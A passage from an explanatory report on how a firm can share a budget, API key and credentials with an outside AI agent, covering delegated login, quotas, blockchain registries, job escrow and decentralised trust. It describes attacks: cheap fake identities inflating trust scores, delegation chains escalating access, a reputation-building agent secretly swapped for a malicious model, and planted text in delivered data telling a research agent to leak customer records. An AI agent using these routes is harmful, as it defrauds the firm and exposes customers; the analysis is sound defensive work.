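| Less to steal | The custodian sets limits | The custodian sets limits | The custodian sets limits |

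The firm enters the open tier as soon as it admits the outside agent. It may also leave the first tier by accident. Reid and colleagues warn that if a supplier or customer starts using its own agent, the firm's system includes an agent the firm doesn't govern. The firm could bring the outside agent into the middle tier by hiring it only through a marketplace that identifies its members and can expel them.

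### An accountable principal

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in to online services, so that a service can check who the user is, which agent is acting for them and what the user allows it to do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single running instances, such as one chat session. Each identifier would lead to information about the instance, including whom to contact if it malfunctions.

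Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a small working system of this kind. The user asks an authorisation server for a session key for an agent and states how far the agent is trusted. The agent collects the key, which the server issues to it only once. When the agent logs in to a website, the site displays a random number, and the agent returns a hash computed from that number and the key. The site gets the same key from the server, repeats the calculation and compares the results. In the example settings, a highly trusted agent must log in again after two hours, and an agent with low trust after five minutes.

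The login proves that a registered user authorised this agent to use this site, but it doesn't show which model the agent runs or whether planted text has misdirected it. The user also chooses the trust level. That is reasonable for the user's own data, but the custodian should set the level for the firm's $500.

A named principal gives the firm somebody to bill, sue or exclude, and that principal remains answerable for past conduct after replacing the agent. This is very useful if the principal has assets in a country where the firm can bring a claim. If the principal is a company with no money, a judgment against it is no more useful than a complaint about an anonymous key.

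### Quotas for principals instead of agents

Delegation also lets the custodian count principals instead of agents, so a principal gets no larger share by registering nine agents than by registering one. The firm still has to choose the quota carefully. Suppose the custodian applies max-min sharing to principals, with a limit of 100 API calls a day. The firm's three agents want 130 calls in total and the outside principal wants 60, so each principal gets 50. That leaves the firm's agents with about 17 each, while the outsider gets 50 instead of the 27 it would have received if the custodian had shared the calls among the four agents.

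Since the firm pays for the key, it would do better to give outsiders a fixed quota, perhaps five calls a day for each principal. A controller can get around this with fronts, such as people who lend their names for a fee, companies with no assets, or stolen identities. If a front costs $30 to set up and a day's five calls are worth $1, the front pays for itself in a month. A lower quota makes fronts less profitable but also makes the arrangement less useful to honest outsiders.

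A single limit shared by all outsiders works even if the custodian cannot tell them apart. If the limit is ten calls a day, an outsider posing as twenty can still use no more than ten of the firm's calls, though it may crowd out an honest newcomer.

### What identification costs

A principal that signs every request reveals what it is working on. A firm that sees a competitor's name next to searches about battery suppliers, for example, could learn of a product plan. A registrar could check the principal's documents and give the firm only a pseudonym, releasing the name after a fraud. The pseudonym would have to stay the same at one firm for the quota to work, but it could differ between firms so that they couldn't combine their records. Because the registrar would hold all the names, a break-in there could expose every principal at once.

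Requiring identification also excludes some honest people. A student, or a developer in a country whose documents the registrar doesn't accept, may have an excellent agent and no way to prove who is behind it. Checking documents probably costs more than it saves on a $15 job, but it makes more sense when an agent wants $200 of the firm's money in advance. Offering unidentified agents small jobs on strict terms lets some honest newcomers take part.

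### Payments and registries for strangers

Controllers that won't identify themselves can still stake money. Most proposals for this use blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together.

The payment protocol x402, launched in May 2025, lets a program buy data or API calls over the web without opening an account with the seller. Gatta and colleagues report that it uses stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. If the API provider accepted x402, the outside agent could pay for its own calls and would not need the firm's key. But x402 only moves money and does not hold the payment until somebody has checked the work.

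*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a token that records which blockchain address controls the agent. Clients leave feedback in the reputation registry, and the validation registry holds other evidence, such as hardware attestations. Gatta and colleagues point out that this provides a "protocol identity" but not an economic one, because nothing ties the address to a person or company that can be held to account. The full specification in Ethereum Improvement Proposals also lets the owner transfer the token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's whole record with it.

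Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for exploring these registries, still listed ERC-8004 as a draft in May, although the standard's contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) were already operating on Ethereum and several other chains. Usage is hard to establish. Giri, a blogger, puts the number of registered agents at about 20,000, while RNWY, a company in this market, advertises more than 150,000 without saying what it counts. Neither figure measures use, since one controller can register thousands of agents that never do a job. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few projects that explicitly implement ERC-8004, and found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written for AI agents were final, though developers often put drafts into production.

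### How job escrow works

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an escrow for jobs between strangers. A client pays, a provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider has earned the money. The proposal dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in November.

Suppose the firm hires the outside agent to compile a dataset for $40. The firm creates the job with a deadline and an evaluator, the two sides agree on the price, and the firm pays $40 into the contract. The agent delivers the dataset and records a reference to it, such as its hash. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the agent, perhaps minus a fee. If the evaluator rejects the work, the firm gets its $40 back. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the firm.

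The escrow protects the firm from paying for nothing, but it takes no deposit from the outside agent. An agent that delivers worthless work therefore loses only its time and the transaction cost.

It also gives little protection when a job requires the client's money up front. In one of the proposal's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange one currency for another. The contract holds the agent's fee but sends the client's capital straight to the agent, which has to hand over the exchanged money before it can submit the work. Crapis and colleagues present this requirement as a safeguard, but an agent that receives $200 and submits nothing keeps the $200 and forfeits only its fee. Granting the outside agent's request for part of the $500 budget would create the same risk.

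The example program published with the proposal also has an administrator who can replace its code, including the rules for paying out the escrow. A firm that uses it trusts that administrator as a custodian.

### Who judges the work

The draft allows the client to be the evaluator, so the firm could take the dataset, reject it and recover its $40. It could also get the refund by doing nothing, because the refund after the deadline applies to finished work that nobody has judged. Crapis and colleagues argue that locking the money protects the provider once work has started, but this holds only if the evaluator is independent. The draft has no process for appeal or arbitration.

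An independent evaluator may have its own bias. The example program pays the evaluator's optional fee only on approval, so the evaluator earns more by approving bad work than by rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove this incentive.

In *ERC-8183*, a discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one contributor suggests that evaluators deposit money and lose it if they judge badly. Software would assign evaluators pseudo-randomly, weighted by deposit size, so the client couldn't choose a friendly one. A later post (2026) reports that an evaluator with a deposit began work on a test network in April and rejected the first job it judged. Somebody still has to decide which evaluators have judged badly, and a large deposit doesn't qualify an evaluator to assess market research.

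Judging is easier when a computer can repeat the work. A developer in another thread, *ERC-8004*, describes a system called AgentChain in which the worker deposits collateral and anyone may challenge the result. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to one eighth of the remaining steps. Eleven rounds are enough for four billion steps, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. The system then checks the remaining step, and the loser forfeits its collateral. This method suits exact calculations, but it can't settle whether a market report overlooked an important competitor, because no single step of the computation is wrong.

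### Harm that a deposit cannot repair

Suppose losing the customer database would cost the firm $200,000, and the outside agent offers a $1,000 deposit in return for the production key. If the agent deletes the database, the firm keeps the $1,000 and bears the other $199,000. A $200,000 deposit would exclude almost every honest developer, and it still would not recover the customers' records. An attacker whom a rival has paid $300,000 could forfeit that deposit and still keep $100,000.

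A deposit can secure against losses that can be proved and that money can make good. It doesn't justify giving an agent a safety-critical credential, because misuse could cause harm that money can't repair, such as the loss of a database or, more seriously, an injury to a laboratory worker.

### Leaving less to steal

The custodian can also arrange the work so that cheating gains very little. Suppose the firm wants $150 of market data, which the outside agent can supply in ten parts worth $15 each.

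| Terms | Most the agent can take without delivering | Most the firm can take without paying |
|---|---|---|
| $150 in advance | $150 | Nothing |
| $15 before each part | $15 | Nothing |
| $15 after each part | Nothing | $15 of data |
| $150 at the end | Nothing | $150 of data |

When the firm pays after each part, it never has to trust the agent with money, and the agent risks losing only $15 if the firm doesn't pay. The agent's controller has to cover its own costs until each payment arrives, which is easier when the parts are small. Escrow could also protect the $15 if the evaluator's fee is low enough.

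Advances of $15 look almost as safe, but only if the controller can't keep returning under new identities. With twenty identities, it could take $300 and never repay it. The custodian would need a ceiling on the total unpaid advances to all unknown agents, like the one on API calls.

If the job requires a purchase, the custodian can pay the seller directly under a grant for that single operation, so the agent never holds the money. The agent may still recommend an overpriced dataset from a seller that its controller runs, so the firm should approve the seller and compare prices.

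These payment terms don't protect the firm from harmful content in the delivered data, which could include text that instructs the research agent to disclose customer records. A separate agent with no access to the budget, confidential files or production key should read the data first and pass on only the fields the firm needs.

### Central registries and decentralised identity

A central registry can check documents, suspend cheats and tell the custodian when several agents have the same owner. It can also exclude people unfairly, monitor whom they deal with, or go out of service. Ramil and colleagues argue that central identifiers don't suit agents that people copy and retire at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. This is a good argument against registering every copy, but a weaker one against registering principals, because people and companies don't multiply that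 fast and one registered principal can sign for any number of short-lived agents.

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) presents a prototype without a central registry. An operator creates an agent's key pair without needing permission, then publishes signed statements that describe the agent, delegate authority and vouch for other agents. The statements travel through relays, which are servers that store and forward messages but cannot forge them. The operator also publishes a hash of the agent's next key in advance. Only the operator can replace a stolen key, because the new key must match that hash. The old key keeps working for an hour by default while others learn of the change.

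In tests on one computer, the median time was 0.062 milliseconds to check a chain of four delegations, 236 milliseconds to replace a key, and 337 milliseconds for a withdrawn delegation to show as withdrawn on all three relays. These times exclude real internet delays, but they suggest that speed isn't a serious obstacle. Larsen and Moghaddam did not run a central registry for comparison. Their table of ten systems gives NostrAgent full marks on six of the seven criteria they chose.

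The design lets an untrusted agent pass on more access than it was given, because a blank list of resources means "unrestricted" and the check compares each delegation only with the one directly above it. If the firm lets the outside agent read one folder, the agent can delegate to a subagent with the list left blank, and the subagent can then delegate access to the customer records. Larsen and Moghaddam advise filling in the list at every step, but the firm doesn't control what the outside agent writes, so the custodian would have to reject any chain with a blank list.

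Relays also don't compare their contents, so a dishonest operator could publish conflicting versions of a statement to different relays. A custodian that queries only the relays holding one version wouldn't notice. Decentralisation doesn't provide privacy here either, because the statements agents use to vouch for each other are public.

### The price of a fabricated reputation

NostrAgent scores an agent by following chains of vouching from sources that the custodian already trusts:

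trust = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ),

where each c is the contribution of one chain. With full confidence at every step, a chain of one step contributes 0.5, two steps 0.25 and three steps 0.125.

Suppose a source that the firm trusts vouches for agent D, which gives D a score of 0.5. D mistakenly vouches for 20 fake identities, and all of them vouch for the outside agent. This creates 20 three-step chains, so the outside agent scores 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 0.93. That is well above D's score, although D's mistake is the outside agent's only real support. The formula treats the chains as independent evidence even though they all share the step from the source to D. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared steps raise scores, but they calculate the error only for a pair of chains.

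The system's main defence against fake identities is to charge for each one. At 1,000 satoshis each (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), five fake identities reached a score of 0.48 and 20 reached 0.998. If a bitcoin is worth $100,000, those scores cost $5 and $20, so an attacker would profit if a custodian released even $50 on the strength of either score. The system also allows only positive vouching, to prevent malicious bad reviews, so a victim can record a theft there only by withdrawing its own earlier support.

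### What control of a key proves

An agent that signs a fresh random number proves that it can use a particular private key at that moment. The custodian can then link the request to earlier ones made with that key, pay the party that did the work, and stop anyone without the key from using a grant issued to that key.

The signature does not show how the agent will behave afterwards, because the controller can keep the key and change everything else about the agent. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly switches to a malicious one. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile. This might reveal a crude substitution, but probably not a model that behaves normally until it has access to something worth stealing. The 19 failure modes that Larsen and Moghaddam examined concern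 keys, relays, payments and trust scores, and none involves an agent misusing authority it validly holds.

A key is still useful because the custodian can attach other safeguards to it, such as a deposit, a quota or a principal's signature. Each gives the controller a reason to behave or limits the damage if the controller misbehaves.

### Terms for the outside agent

The firm can offer the outside agent work without making it an equal member of the group.

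| Shared asset | While the principal is unknown | With an identified principal and a contract |
|---|---|---|
| $500 budget | No access to the balance, and $15 after each accepted delivery, up to $150 | Advances of up to $50, secured by a deposit or an enforceable claim |
| Paid API key | Use through the custodian only, within ten calls a day for all outsiders | A separate quota for the principal, still through the custodian |
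| Production key | No use | No use |

The amounts are a judgment based on what the firm can recover. It can recover nothing from an unknown principal, so it pays only for work it has already checked. If there is a contract, the firm can justify an advance because it has a claim to the money, and $50 is small enough to write off if that claim fails.

The ten API calls leave 90 for the firm's own agents. The custodian should restrict the outside agent to the kinds of search its job needs, and the firm should check that the provider allows customers to make calls for others. If the provider doesn't, the agent has to buy its own access, through x402 or an ordinary account.

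The outside agent can still propose a change to the live system in writing. The coding agent would test it on a copy without customer data, and the firm's two approvers would decide whether the custodian may carry it out.
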